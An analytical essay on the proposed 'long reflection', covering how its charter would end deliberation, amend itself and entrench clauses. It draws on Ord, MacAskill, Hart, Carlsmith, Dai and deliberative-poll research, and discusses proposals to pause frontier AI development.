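# How a Long Reflection Would End, Change Its Own Rules and Protect Some of Them

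## What is a long reflection, and why does it need rules about its own rules?

A long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity would put off irreversible choices, such as settling other star systems, while people worked out what is worth aiming for. Its main proponents are two philosophers, William MacAskill, who described it in interviews in 2018, and Toby Ord, who made it part of a strategy for humanity in his book *The Precipice* (2020). *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects passages from the interviews, including one in which MacAskill points out that Aristotle thought seriously about ethics and still defended slavery. People today probably hold some views that are just as bad, without knowing which. Humanity may lose the chance to correct these errors if it spreads its values across the galaxy before finding them.

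In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord places the long reflection second in a sequence of three phases. Humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe, then works out what a great future would look like, then brings that future about. Ord calls the safety reached in the first phase existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of anything else that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

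The risk need not be zero, but it can't stay at a moderate level forever. The forum post *what is existential security* quotes Ord's example. At a steady 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk fell by a tenth each century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90%. Safety has to come before reflection because, at a steady 1% per century, a reflection of 10,000 years would have only about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of reaching its end.

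### How long it would last

In a note to *The Precipice*, quoted in the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022), Ord guesses that a long reflection would last "centuries (or more)". Most of the other early figures are larger. MichaelA records that the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford gave "perhaps tens of thousands of years". In one interview, MacAskill pictured some 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another he suggested perhaps a million years. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia-style entry *Long reflection* adds the writer Wei Dai's figure of "thousands or millions of years". MacAskill's later figure, in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, was "many centuries".

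Recent estimates go lower because their authors expect AI to do much of the thinking. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) says a long reflection could take anywhere from months to thousands of years, depending largely on whether human decision-makers defer to AI advisers or insist on going through the whole process themselves. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that AI-assisted reflection might make more progress in a few years than unaided people would in 1,000.

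These are guesses. MacAskill supports the largest by reasoning that if civilisation may last for billions of years, a delay of 10,000 years is almost nothing, since it is only 0.001% of one billion years. That is a fair reason to think little would be lost by waiting, at least for someone who accepts the premise about how long the future is. But it doesn't indicate when the inquiry would be complete, so nobody could derive a closing date from it. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the reflection could be "as long as it needs to be", which leaves open who would decide how long that is.

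MacAskill's essay *Viatopia*, written for the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, uses the word viatopia for a society that has not reached the best future, and may not know what it is, but is on course for something close to it. He now treats the long reflection as one proposal for what a viatopia would be.

An older, related idea is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under his proposal, a powerful AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. The AI would predict where reflection would lead, whereas in a long reflection people would do the reflecting themselves.

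### From one mind to many

Arden Koehler, one of Ord's interviewers, asked him whether the reflection would look less like moral philosophy and more like politics. Ord replied that the three phases come from adopting the "perspective of humanity", which means asking what humanity would do if it were a single coordinated agent. Such an agent would put out the fires, fit alarms and sprinklers, decide what to do with the house, and then do it. Ord granted that in practice people would fight over all this, and that present political discourse falls far below the standard he has in mind.

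A single agent can stop deliberating when it has made up its mind, and can change its method if it dislikes the current one. Ten billion people need rules for both decisions because they will disagree. Some will think the work is finished while others think it has barely started, and some will want to change the procedure because they are losing under it.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated primary rules, which tell people what they must or must not do, from secondary rules, which are rules about the primary ones. He thought a small, close-knit community might live by primary rules alone, but any other would run into trouble because its members would have no way to settle what the rules were, change them deliberately, or decide with authority whether someone had broken one. Hart called the secondary rules that meet these three needs rules of recognition,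 change and adjudication.

"Commit no irreversible act for now" is a primary rule, and the published arguments for a long reflection are mostly arguments for that rule. Hart was writing about legal systems with courts and officials, which a long reflection might not have. His argument still applies fairly well, since it depends only on people living under common rules and disagreeing about them. If anything, it is stronger here, because the exception he allowed was for a small and stable community, and a long reflection would involve billions of people over thousands of years.

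The *charter* of a long reflection is its set of founding rules, written or unwritten. The charter's *termination rule* determines when deliberation is over and who may declare it so. Its *amendment rule* determines how people may change the charter, including the amendment rule itself. *Entrenchment* makes a clause harder to change than the rest of the charter, or impossible to change lawfully. Charters usually entrench a clause by requiring a larger *supermajority* (a required share of votes above one half, such as two thirds) to change it.

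*Lock-in* means that some feature of the world has become very hard to change for a very long time. An entrenched clause doesn't guarantee lock-in, because a later government may simply ignore it. Lock-in can happen without entrenchment, since nobody can recall a fleet of self-copying probes from another galaxy, whatever the charter contains. Lock-in can also start small. MacAskill describes leaders who secure their power for ten years, use those ten to secure a further twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty.

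*Capture* is a faction's use of the process, or of its rules, to secure an outcome that fair deliberation would not have produced. The purpose of the process is to find out what fair deliberation would produce, so nobody knows this in advance. An observer therefore has to look for capture in the procedure rather than the outcome.

### How much Ord and MacAskill specify

They specify very little about these rules. Ord gives an order of phases, an aim and a standard for the debate. The aim is a final answer about the best future or, failing that, the best available compromise. The standard is the sort of consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years. In the interview, he doesn't name a body that would declare the answer found. *Reading List Preview* describes the book's discussion of the long reflection as brief and raises the question of how anyone could know that the process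 was complete.

MacAskill said in 2018 that the structure was an open question on which he would like to see more work. His main advice was to have "as little locked in as possible". *What We Owe the Future* complicates that advice with what he calls the lock-in paradox, that people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. This is in effect an argument for entrenchment. The passages that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in his review of the book, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, suggest protecting certain forms of free speech but give no threshold for changing that protection. Forethought wants viatopian structures to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, but also wants a wide variety of futures to remain possible. An amendment rule would have to settle how to trade one aim against the other.

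*Bootstrapping to viatopia* comes closest to proposing an actual rule. MacAskill imagines a global convention that has one month to write a constitution for a world with advanced AI. The delegates could instead use the month to adopt a temporary constitution that lasts a year, then negotiate again, repeating this for as long as they needed. This is a *sunset clause*, under which a rule or mandate expires on a set date unless someone renews it. MacAskill does not say who would vote on a renewal, what majority it would need, or what would happen if the year ended without agreement. One reader, Jacob Watts, replied that a series of constitutions, each lasting longer than the one before, also describes a world gradually moving into lock-in.

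*For A Deep Reflection* reports that Ord has said he never meant the idea as an exact proposal, so the lack of a voting rule doesn't show that the two were careless. The omission matters only if somebody tries to put the idea into practice.

### What happens where the charter has no rule

Without a termination rule, whoever can act first decides when a long reflection ends. Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that a group has a selfish reason to break the reflection if it believes that the reward for reaching the galaxy first outweighs the extra safety it would gain by waiting. Other groups can work this out too. The more likely they think a break is, the less they expect to gain from waiting, so they also have a reason to go early. Stocker concludes that if everyone knew this, everyone would put the chance of completing the reflection at zero.

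That conclusion is too strong. The unravelling happens only if there is a large prize for moving first and nobody can detect or stop a launch. Stocker allows that institutions might prevent it, though he expects they would have to be authoritarian (Hanson worries that any power strong enough for the job could itself bring about lock-in). The argument is also about enforcement, which a termination rule does not provide. The rule can, more modestly, make an early launch plainly a breach and give people who are tired of waiting a lawful outcome to campaign for. Without it, a group that launches its ships can say, perhaps sincerely, that it has reflected enough and that the reflection is over, and no one can point to anything that makes this false.

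A missing amendment rule has a similar effect. Over centuries, circumstances will change and the charter's wording will no longer fit them. If nobody may alter the words, people will reinterpret them instead, and the power to amend will pass to whoever interprets the charter. Bishop Benjamin Hoadly made the general point in a sermon to George I in 1717, when he said that the true lawgiver is whoever has absolute authority to interpret the law, not the person who first wrote it.

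Hart discussed this remark and thought it went too far. He argued that words have a core of settled meaning, and that an official who ignores the core has stopped applying the rule. Interpreters have real freedom where the meaning is open. Hart's argument is less reassuring for a long reflection's charter than for most modern statutes, because the charter's central term would be "irreversible", and its meaning is open in a great many cases. Stocker unintentionally gives an example. He suggests that people might sustain a very long reflection only if they lived long enough to see the end of it, and then notes that extending human life that much is one of the questions the reflection is supposed to decide. Whoever rules on whether such a treatment counts as irreversible would settle a large part of the charter's content.

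### The example assembly

An invented case makes the rules easier to test. Suppose that an assembly of 100 delegates conducts the reflection under a charter of three clauses:

1. While the assembly sits, nobody may commit an irreversible act.
2. The reflection ends when 67 delegates vote to end it.
3. The assembly may change any clause of the charter by 67 votes.

Clause 1 is a primary rule in Hart's sense. Clause 2 is the termination rule. Clause 3 is the amendment rule, and it applies to itself because "any clause" includes clause 3. No clause is entrenched, because the same threshold applies to amending all of them, and no clause sets a date on which the mandate lapses.

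Any 34 delegates who vote together can keep the reflection going and the charter unchanged, because the other 66 are one vote short of the 67 needed to end the reflection or amend the charter. A group of 67 can end the reflection under clause 2, or it can keep the assembly in session and use clause 3 to delete the ban in clause 1. If it deletes the ban, the reflection formally continues, but anyone may do anything.

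The charter also lacks a rule of adjudication. Suppose a company wants to sell a treatment that triples the human lifespan. Sixty delegates think the treatment is reversible enough to permit, and 40 think the ban covers it. Sixty votes are too few to amend clause 1, so its wording stays the same. But someone has to tell the company whether it can sell the treatment, and the charter doesn't assign that decision to anyone. If the presiding officer steps in and approves the treatment, one person has narrowed the ban, a change that would have taken 67 votes by amendment.

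## What would count as the deliberation being finished?

The example assembly ends its reflection when 67 delegates vote to end it, but its charter has no criteria for when they should vote that way. *Reading List Preview* quotes a passage of *The Precipice* in which Ord suggests what to look for, setting out three goals, each a fallback for the one before. The best result would be the true answer to which future is best, if moral questions have true answers. Failing that, Ord wants the answer that people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If even an ideal process left some disputes standing, he would settle for the best conciliation of the remaining views. In a note, he discusses deals in which the holders of different worldviews divide the galaxies among themselves.

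### What a delegate could observe

If some delegates claimed to have found the true answer, the others would want a check that doesn't rely on the claimants' judgement. Arithmetic has such checks. A reader of Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) imagines someone who spends a century trying to factorise a 2,048-bit number, finds the factors 2 and 7, and assumes that whatever is left is prime. Then a stranger gives him another factor, and one division proves him wrong. The reader uses this example to argue that a process can miss something crucial even when the person using it fully endorses it. Ethics has no accepted equivalent of the division. Delegates could only collect indirect signs, such as the answer's having survived every objection so far, and a false answer could do that too if nobody had yet thought of the right objection.

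To test whether they had reached the answer an ideal process would give, the delegates would have to know what that process was and where it led. They can't run an ideal process, but they could use the convergence test, in which they would run several good processes separately and see whether all of them reached the same answer.

Conciliation is the easiest of Ord's goals to observe. It is reached when every party has accepted a deal and nobody can propose another that all of them would prefer. But many deals meet this condition. If two groups are dividing ten galaxies and each wants as many as possible, a split of five and five meets it and so does a split of nine and one, because any change would leave one group with fewer galaxies. To choose the best conciliation, the delegates would need a standard of fairness, and they may disagree about what is fair.

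The assembly also needs evidence to fall back from one goal to the next. Before it gives up on convergence and starts to bargain, it has to decide that the remaining disputes are, in Ord's words, "beyond the power of reason to resolve". A long record of failure doesn't establish that. Mathematicians tried for about 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem before Andrew Wiles succeeded in the 1990s. Anyone who declared the problem hopeless in 1900 would have been wrong, despite more than 250 years of failed attempts.

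### Whether people would converge

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. The idealised version might have full information, a vivid imagination and unlimited time to think. Carlsmith objects that there are many ways to idealise someone, and he sees no reason to expect them all to lead to the same values.

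Part of the trouble is the order in which people learn things. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist has to decide whether her ideal self would read it. She will think it opened her eyes if she reads it, and that she avoided a kind of brainwashing if she doesn't. Full information doesn't settle which view is correct, because she could know exactly how the book would change her and still not know whether to read it.

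She might try to settle it by asking which process her ideal self would endorse. Carlsmith replies that this test is too easy to pass, since someone could brainwash her into wanting only paperclips and being grateful for the brainwashing. A termination rule based on the approval of everyone who has been through the process would face the same problem, since a successful cult could also claim its members' approval.

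Carlsmith also finds no natural place to stop checking. If the standard is what ten copies of a person would conclude after a thousand years, with ten more copies approving every step, it could just as well require a hundred copies or a billion years. He compares extending the process this way to a game of naming the largest number. So even a full description of the ideal process wouldn't specify where it ends, and somebody would have to choose.

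In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defends a more modest version, in which people improve themselves in small steps, trusting their slightly improved selves to choose the next step better than they could now. This is sensible advice for starting a reflection, when some faults are obvious and urgent, but it is less useful for ending one. Christiano agrees that after a few steps the hard questions about which idealisations are best come back. Carlsmith allows for partial convergence. His possible ideal selves may agree on what to rule out, since almost none of them would want to spend the universe's resources on eating bricks, even if they never agree on what to build.

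Carlsmith is writing about one mind. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask a question about many people in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025): would most people with power come to understand what makes the future good, and also be moved to bring it about? They think this is unlikely, even under fairly good conditions. People now agree about health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once people can get exactly what they want. For example, someone who values pleasure and someone who values the satisfaction of preferences both want to cure malaria. Given enough technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left, which the second would regard as a disaster.

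A comment in the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* gives another example. Some people think a great future must be recognisably human, and others think it must belong to worthy successors who are radically unlike us. Both groups want to avoid an AI catastrophe, but they may disagree profoundly about what should come afterwards.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, whichever way they go, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart. The comparison treats reflection as at least partly a random walk, which is part of what is in dispute. If good arguments pull people towards particular views, longer reflection will bring them closer together.

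Their main argument doesn't depend on the picture. If there are moral truths, the correct view may well strike people as alien, and they may decline to act on it or even to learn it. If there are none, people have little reason to reach exactly the same view. Even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best and what sorts of brain produce them most efficiently.

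This is a strong argument against *exact* convergence. How much it matters depends on another of Forethought's claims, that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value. A reader who thinks many different futures would be nearly equally good can accept the argument about utilitarians and brains and still expect people to converge closely enough.

But if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, a convergence test might never be met, and under a charter that relied on it alone, the reflection might never end. They put more hope in trade, which could bring about the kind of conciliation Ord describes. If most people want a familiar human future and a minority are utilitarians who want as much wellbeing as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority everything else within reach, and both groups would get nearly all they wanted.

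### When agreement is weak evidence

Even if everyone agreed, the delegates would need to know why. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite the Mormon Church, which had treated polygamy as a defining religious practice. In 1890, after heavy pressure from the US federal government, its president announced a divine revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. An observer who looked only at Mormon opinion today would see a moral question that the Church had resolved and would miss the role federal pressure played.

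Copying is less dramatic, but it can remove most of the evidence a vote provides. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each delegate who thinks it through independently has a 60% chance of choosing the right one. Starting from even odds, each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against it divides them by 1.5. A 67 to 33 vote among such delegates leaves a surplus of 34 votes, so the odds that the majority is right are 1.5³⁴, or about 970,000 to one.

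If all 100 delegates vote the same way, but each has followed one of five opinion leaders, the assembly has only five independent judgements, and 1.5⁵ is about 7.6. By this measure, a unanimous vote can be far weaker evidence than a divided one.

Shared blind spots are harder to deal with, because independence within the assembly doesn't remove them. If there is a 10% chance that an error common to the whole culture leads everyone to the wrong answer, the majority will be wrong at least 10% of the time, however many delegates there are. Much past moral progress happened because mistreated people organised, protested and argued their case. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that chickens, of which people slaughter about 200 million a day, can't do this. Neither can people who don't yet exist, or digital minds designed never to complain.

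They and Carlsmith also worry about ideas so catchy that almost anyone who considers them adopts them, true or not. Separate groups could all fall for such an idea, and the convergence test would then give a false positive. A faction might also manufacture agreement, which would be a form of capture. Agreement is stronger evidence if it comes from groups that began with very different views, had little contact, and let their members dissent without being punished. None of these conditions rules out a blind spot that all humans share.

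### What deliberation does to people's opinions

The best measurements bearing on convergence come from deliberative polls, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) used data from nine of these polls, covering thirteen issues. In each poll, the organisers interviewed a random sample of the public and sent them balanced briefing materials. The participants then spent a weekend in randomly assigned small groups with neutral moderators, put questions to competing experts and answered the interview questions again. Six of the polls were about electricity supply in Texas. The others dealt with the British monarchy, Australia's choice between a queen and a president, and local matters in New Haven, Connecticut.

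List and colleagues asked whether deliberation prevents voting cycles. Suppose a third of a group ranks three options in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This would be awkward for a termination rule, because whichever option the group chooses, a majority would prefer another and want to reopen the decision.

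Cycles can't occur if preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options can be put in a line so that everyone likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. Coal, gas and wind might form such a line, from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean. People could then favour any of the three, but nobody would rank gas last. List and colleagues measured how close each group came to this by finding the line that fitted the most participants' rankings and taking the share of participants it fitted, so a score of 1 means that it fitted everyone.

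They also measured plain agreement by squaring the share of participants who put each option first and adding up the squares. The score is 1 if everyone has the same favourite. The table gives averages from their figures, grouped by how much public attention the issue had already received.

| Prior attention | Issues | Single-peakedness before | Change | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
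| Low | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 | −0.005 |
| High | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 | +0.014 |

Across all thirteen issues, single-peakedness rose by 0.101 on average and agreement fell by 0.046. Agreement rose on only four issues. In other words, participants generally came to share an understanding of what the dispute was about without coming to share an answer. (Issues with fewer options start with a higher minimum score for single-peakedness, but the pattern holds when List and colleagues make a rough correction for this.)

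This happened in one of the Texas polls. Before the weekend, 149 participants had a first preference, and 103 of them wanted new wind or solar plants. Afterwards 224 had one, and 115 of them preferred conservation, 65 wind or solar, and the rest something else. First preferences were now more evenly divided, and a majority preferred conservation to each of the other options. The majority's choice changed in this way on eight of the thirteen issues.

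Learning seems to explain at least part of the effect. Participants who knew the most at the end of the weekend moved 0.147 closer to single-peakedness, compared with 0.052 for the rest. This suggests that they weren't just taking cues from politicians. On the three prominent issues, the less knowledgeable half moved further from single-peakedness.

This is some evidence against the hope that informed people of goodwill will end up agreeing if they talk for long enough. But the participants had only a weekend, and they chose among three to five options that the organisers had written, whereas a long reflection would have to come up with its own. The stakes would also be higher in a long reflection. A writer for Democracy Journal who watched a deliberative poll noted that the participants fill in surveys rather than vote, because no political authority is waiting for their judgement. Delegates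 who knew that their answer might decide the future of the galaxy would have much stronger reasons to bargain, bluff and hold out.

A charter could set a lower standard and end deliberation when people agree on what they disagree about. This would be enough to start negotiating a conciliation, and it looks more achievable than agreement on the answer. Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, argue that this kind of agreement is very demanding and leaves little room for pluralism. Their example is a choice between banning religious schools, allowing private ones and funding them publicly. One voter might see this as a question of how much religious education should be available, which puts the options on a line with private schools in the middle. Another might care mainly that rich and poor have the same choices. She could prefer either public funding or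 a ban to private schools that only some families can afford, and so rank the middle option last. To make her preferences fit the line, the others would have to persuade her that the dispute isn't about equality, which is a large part of what they were arguing about.

Deliberation can also drive people apart. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie describe an experiment in which about 60 residents of two Colorado cities discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups. The groups from Boulder, a liberal city, became more liberal and those from Colorado Springs, a conservative city, became more conservative, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. Members of the same group came to agree with each other more, while the two cities moved further apart.

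Fishkin (2025), in *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive*, argues that deliberation can reduce polarisation. He has a stake in deliberative polling, but his finding is compatible with the Colorado one. A deliberative poll mixes people at random and gives them balanced materials and a moderator, whereas the Colorado groups consisted mostly of people who already leaned the same way. Over centuries people would choose their own company, so without rules about who talks to whom, a long reflection might resemble the Colorado groups more than a deliberative poll. Anyone who then measured opinion inside a single community would find it converging, even if the communities still disagreed with one another.

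### When stopping would be worth it

A long reflection might reasonably stop before it has found the best answer, since a catastrophe could strike while people are still thinking. The invented model below illustrates how to weigh the benefit of more thinking against that risk.

Let V(t) be the share of achievable value that humanity would secure by stopping after t years, and let h be the yearly risk of a catastrophe that destroys everything. The chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht), so the aim is to maximise V(t)e^(−ht). The derivative is (V′ − hV)e^(−ht), which is zero when V′/V = h. People should keep deliberating as long as another year would increase the value they secure by a larger percentage than the risk of catastrophe in that year.

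Now suppose that V(t) = 1 − 0.5e^(−t/100). Stopping at once would secure half of the achievable value, and each century of thought would close about 63% of the remaining gap. V′/V starts at 1% per year and falls steadily. The best stopping date is t = 100 ln(0.5 + 0.005/h), which is about 392 years if h = 0.0001, or roughly 1% per century, and about 170 years if h = 0.001.

Reflecting for too long can be worse than not reflecting at all. At the lower risk, stopping after 392 years has an expected value of 0.95, while reflecting for 10,000 years has only 0.37, compared with 0.5 for not reflecting. MacAskill's case for a wait of that length therefore holds only once the yearly risk is very small.

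The best date is also very sensitive to how fast people learn. If the same progress took ten times as long, t/1,000 would replace t/100 in the formula for V.

| Yearly risk | Fast learning | Slow learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 392 years | 1,705 years |
| 0.001 | 170 years | 0 years |

Slower learning makes the reflection more than four times as long at the lower risk, and not worth starting at the higher one.

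The model leaves out any risk that continues after the reflection ends. A danger that humanity would face whether or not the reflection had ended is no reason to hurry, so h should include only the extra risk that comes from waiting.

A more serious problem is that nobody inside the process knows V. To know that humanity has secured 90% of the achievable value, people would have to know what 100% looks like, which is what the reflection is supposed to discover. They can see how often their opinions change, but a long period of stability wouldn't be enough to show that V′ has fallen close to zero, because opinions also stop changing when people are stuck. In Aristotle's Greece, for example, slavery had been a settled institution for many generations.

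The rule can fail badly if V is flat for a while before it rises. Suppose that V stays at 0.5 for 200 years and only then begins to rise along the faster curve. In year one V′/V is zero, which is less than h, so under the rule as stated everyone would stop and accept half of the achievable value. The best policy at the lower risk would be to wait 592 years, for an expected value of 0.93, but only someone who could see the whole curve would know this.

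One partial remedy is to count arguments instead of opinions. *Reading List Preview* suggests that the range of possible moral views might be infinite but bounded, so that after listening to enough cultures people would have heard roughly everything. Biologists face a similar problem when they judge how many species they have yet to find, and they use a statistical tool called the Good–Turing estimate. The chance that the next observation is something new is roughly the number of things seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If the assembly had logged 2,000 submissions and 40 of them made a point that appeared nowhere else, the next submission would have about a 2% chance of containing a new argument.

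This at least gives the delegates a number they can check. But it assumes that future arguments will come from the same sort of source as past ones, and a new kind of mind or a new experience could suddenly make that false. It also gives a decisive objection no more weight than a trivial one.

### Dai's objection

All of this assumes that more time spent thinking tends to improve the answer. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai objects that the name "long reflection" suggests humanity's main problem is a lack of time, when he thinks it is that people are flawed. They are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and they don't realise how bad. They care a lot about status, and much of human morality works as a status game that discourages careful thought. Flattery, charismatic leaders and plausible-sounding arguments easily mislead them. They also don't understand what philosophy is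 well enough to know how to fix any of this. Dai expects these faults to be hard to correct even with help from AI, and he proposes a long process of self-correction that may not succeed.

Of the problems on the list, poor calibration probably does the most damage to the decision about when to stop. Dai worries that people might end the process early out of collective overconfidence. A vote that the work is finished is itself a philosophical judgement, so people who overrate their own philosophy will tend to vote that way too soon. Dai cites the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder claimed to be making money in order to give it away, but one reader answers that its collapse looks more like fraud and bad incentives than a failure of philosophy. Even without that example, Carlsmith's point about self-approving processes supports much the same worry.

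Ord's reply to Dai in the comments is the best answer so far. He thinks correcting these flaws would be part of a long reflection, so the two proposals aren't rivals. He points out that humanity has made great moral progress over the last three thousand years, often in terrible conditions and with very few people free to think. Those people had all the flaws on Dai's list. If the process worked as well as it did under those circumstances, it should succeed if we remove the traps it could get stuck in and give it enough time. Ideally, Ord would give it thousands of years, and he has calculated that people could take up to millions before losing an appreciable fraction of the future to the delay.

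This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that flawed people can't make progress. But it depends on the historical record, and Moorhouse and MacAskill give two reasons to be cautious about that record. People who hold modern values will naturally see history as progress towards those values. The trend may also owe a lot to chance, since a different winner of the Second World War or the Cold War could have left the world with much more authoritarian values that its inhabitants also regarded as progress. Dai's main hope is that moral progress will continue, though he finds past progress mysterious.

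Ord and Dai still disagree about the order. Ord wants humanity to reach safety first and reflect afterwards. He accepts that some traps will appear only along the way, but expects them to develop slowly enough for people to notice. Dai thinks humanity can't be secure until most of the correction is done, since flawed people could make a mistake early on and never recover from it.

Neither of them gives people a way to tell when they have finished. One reader asked Dai how anyone would know when humans were safe. Another suggested building a mathematical model of the tension between technology and culture, testing it against history, and declaring humanity safe once the model showed a stable system. A third comment was that the answer had always seemed likely to be "never", which made the proposal a non-starter.

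## Who ends the reflection, and what happens if nobody decides?

No test can show that the reflection is complete, so a charter has to give somebody the authority to end it anyway. The charter also has to say what happens if they do nothing, whether from deadlock, neglect or self-interest. Over centuries this is likely to happen many times, and the outcome will then depend on the default the charter sets.

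A charter could end the assembly's mandate on a fixed date, or when a named body certifies that humanity has passed some test. It could let the delegates vote to end the mandate, or include a sunset clause so that the mandate lapses unless they renew it.

| Rule | If nobody acts | Who gains from inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The reflection ends | Whoever is readiest to act the next morning |
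| Certified test | It continues | The certifiers, and anyone content with things as they are |
| Vote to stop | It continues | A minority that wants to go on |
| Expiry unless renewed | It ends | A minority that wants to stop |

A fixed date leaves the least room for manipulation, since moving it takes an amendment. But the founders must choose it at the start, when they know least. In the previous section's invented model, the best stopping date ranged from zero to about 1,700 years, depending on two unknown numbers. A known date also changes how people behave before it arrives. For example, a company with ships ready to launch on the last day has little reason to accept a compromise the week before.

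A certified test can adapt to what people learn, but someone has to define the test and choose the certifiers. AI developers face a smaller version of this problem. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, proposed that developers stay below a shared limit on capability until they can monitor their models better. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), he wants them to agree on how to measure progress and what a developer must demonstrate before going past the limit. One measure he proposes is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. But each company tests on different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity, so Pachocki wants to combine several measures. Moral understanding would be even harder to measure, because there is no accepted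 set of questions with known answers.

Certifiers may also have their own reasons to wait. Stocker wonders why people who had managed to run a collective philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. A panel whose income and standing came from the project would have even less reason to end it.

A supermajority rule lets a minority prolong the reflection if the vote is on stopping, or end it if the vote is on renewing. In the example assembly, ending the reflection takes 67 votes, so 34 delegates can keep it going. If the mandate instead lapsed every ten years unless 67 delegates renewed it, the same 34 could end it. A lower threshold for renewal, such as 51 votes, would prevent this, but it would let a bare majority of delegates extend their own jobs.

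The charter should also specify whether the ban on irreversible acts ends with the delegates' mandate. If it does, the expiry date starts a race among everyone who wants to reach the galaxy first. If only the mandate ends, the delegates lose their seats, but nobody may launch anything until a new assembly meets. This makes a race less likely, but the ban could continue forever if nobody managed to form a new assembly.

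### Extending the reflection a month at a time

MacAskill's bootstrapping proposal relies on repeated renewal. In his first example, the country that leads in AI pauses frontier development for one month at the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI greatly speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. By the end of the month, the country's leaders may decide to add another month, then several more, and so on. Similarly, in his constitutional version, a one-month convention can adopt a one-year constitution and then renegotiate.

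MacAskill gives two main reasons for starting with a short pause. The leading country could plausibly pause for a month on its own and still keep its lead, whereas it would be far harder to get anyone to accept a pause of decades. Its leaders would also decide on each extension later, when they would know more about the situation and have better AI advice than anyone has now. He also thinks the depth of reflection could grow in this way, since leaders who think a little harder about the future may realise that they ought to think much harder.

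In January 2026 MacAskill published a fuller plan for a convention, which he described as work in progress that he didn't expect to pursue. A panel of leading experts would decide whether the intelligence explosion had begun, guided by technical benchmarks, figures for AI investment and economic indicators. The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier AI development for a month once the panel decided that it had, and to host the convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and refrained from aggressive acts, such as stealing the trained parameters of American models. The delegates would draft treaties on matters with little existing regulation, including limits on AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital beings.

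The panel certifies only the start. MacAskill says that the convention could continue if it needed more time, but he assigns nobody the job of deciding when it has had enough. Since the United States would be pausing voluntarily, and he expects it to be in charge anyway, the American government would probably make that decision in practice. If the month ended without a decision, development would resume, which would favour the country in the lead.

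MacAskill considers the objection that treaties made this way would be unenforceable because the United States might soon have overwhelming power. He replies that the country might keep its word anyway, and that the treaties could include guarantees, such as an agreement to carry out further AI development jointly. The starting test could also fail. The experts might declare an intelligence explosion because some benchmark had been reached when none was happening, or everyone might wait for a threshold that was never reached while slower dangers built up.

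### Would it last only as long as it needs to?

MacAskill says that his constitutional process would take "as long, but only as long, as it needs to". That is true only if the people who vote on each extension can tell whether they need more time, and vote accordingly. The previous section gave reasons to doubt that they can tell. Whether they would vote accordingly depends heavily on what they would lose by extending the process.

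Suppose the leading country is six months ahead and its rivals don't pause. The first month of the pause uses up a sixth of the lead, and the sixth month uses up all that remains. So each extension would be harder to agree to than the last, and the process might end well before it had the time it needed. If the rivals verifiably pause as well, the lead doesn't shrink and the problem mostly goes away. MacAskill's January plan offers them seats at the convention in return for pausing, so their willingness to pause depends a lot on whether those seats are worth having when the host has the final say.

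Jacob Watts, who raised the worry about gradual lock-in, also questions what would turn a short pause into a longer one. Leaders who entrench themselves want power throughout, but participants in a reflection may change what they want as they go along, so their motive to continue is less obvious. MacAskill hopes that they will come to see the value of reflecting. Some might, but a quiet month could just as easily convince others that the danger was exaggerated. Another reader of MacAskill pointed out that people who want AI to develop quickly may oppose even a one-month pause because they expect it to lead to longer ones, especially if its supporters say openly that they hope to extend it.

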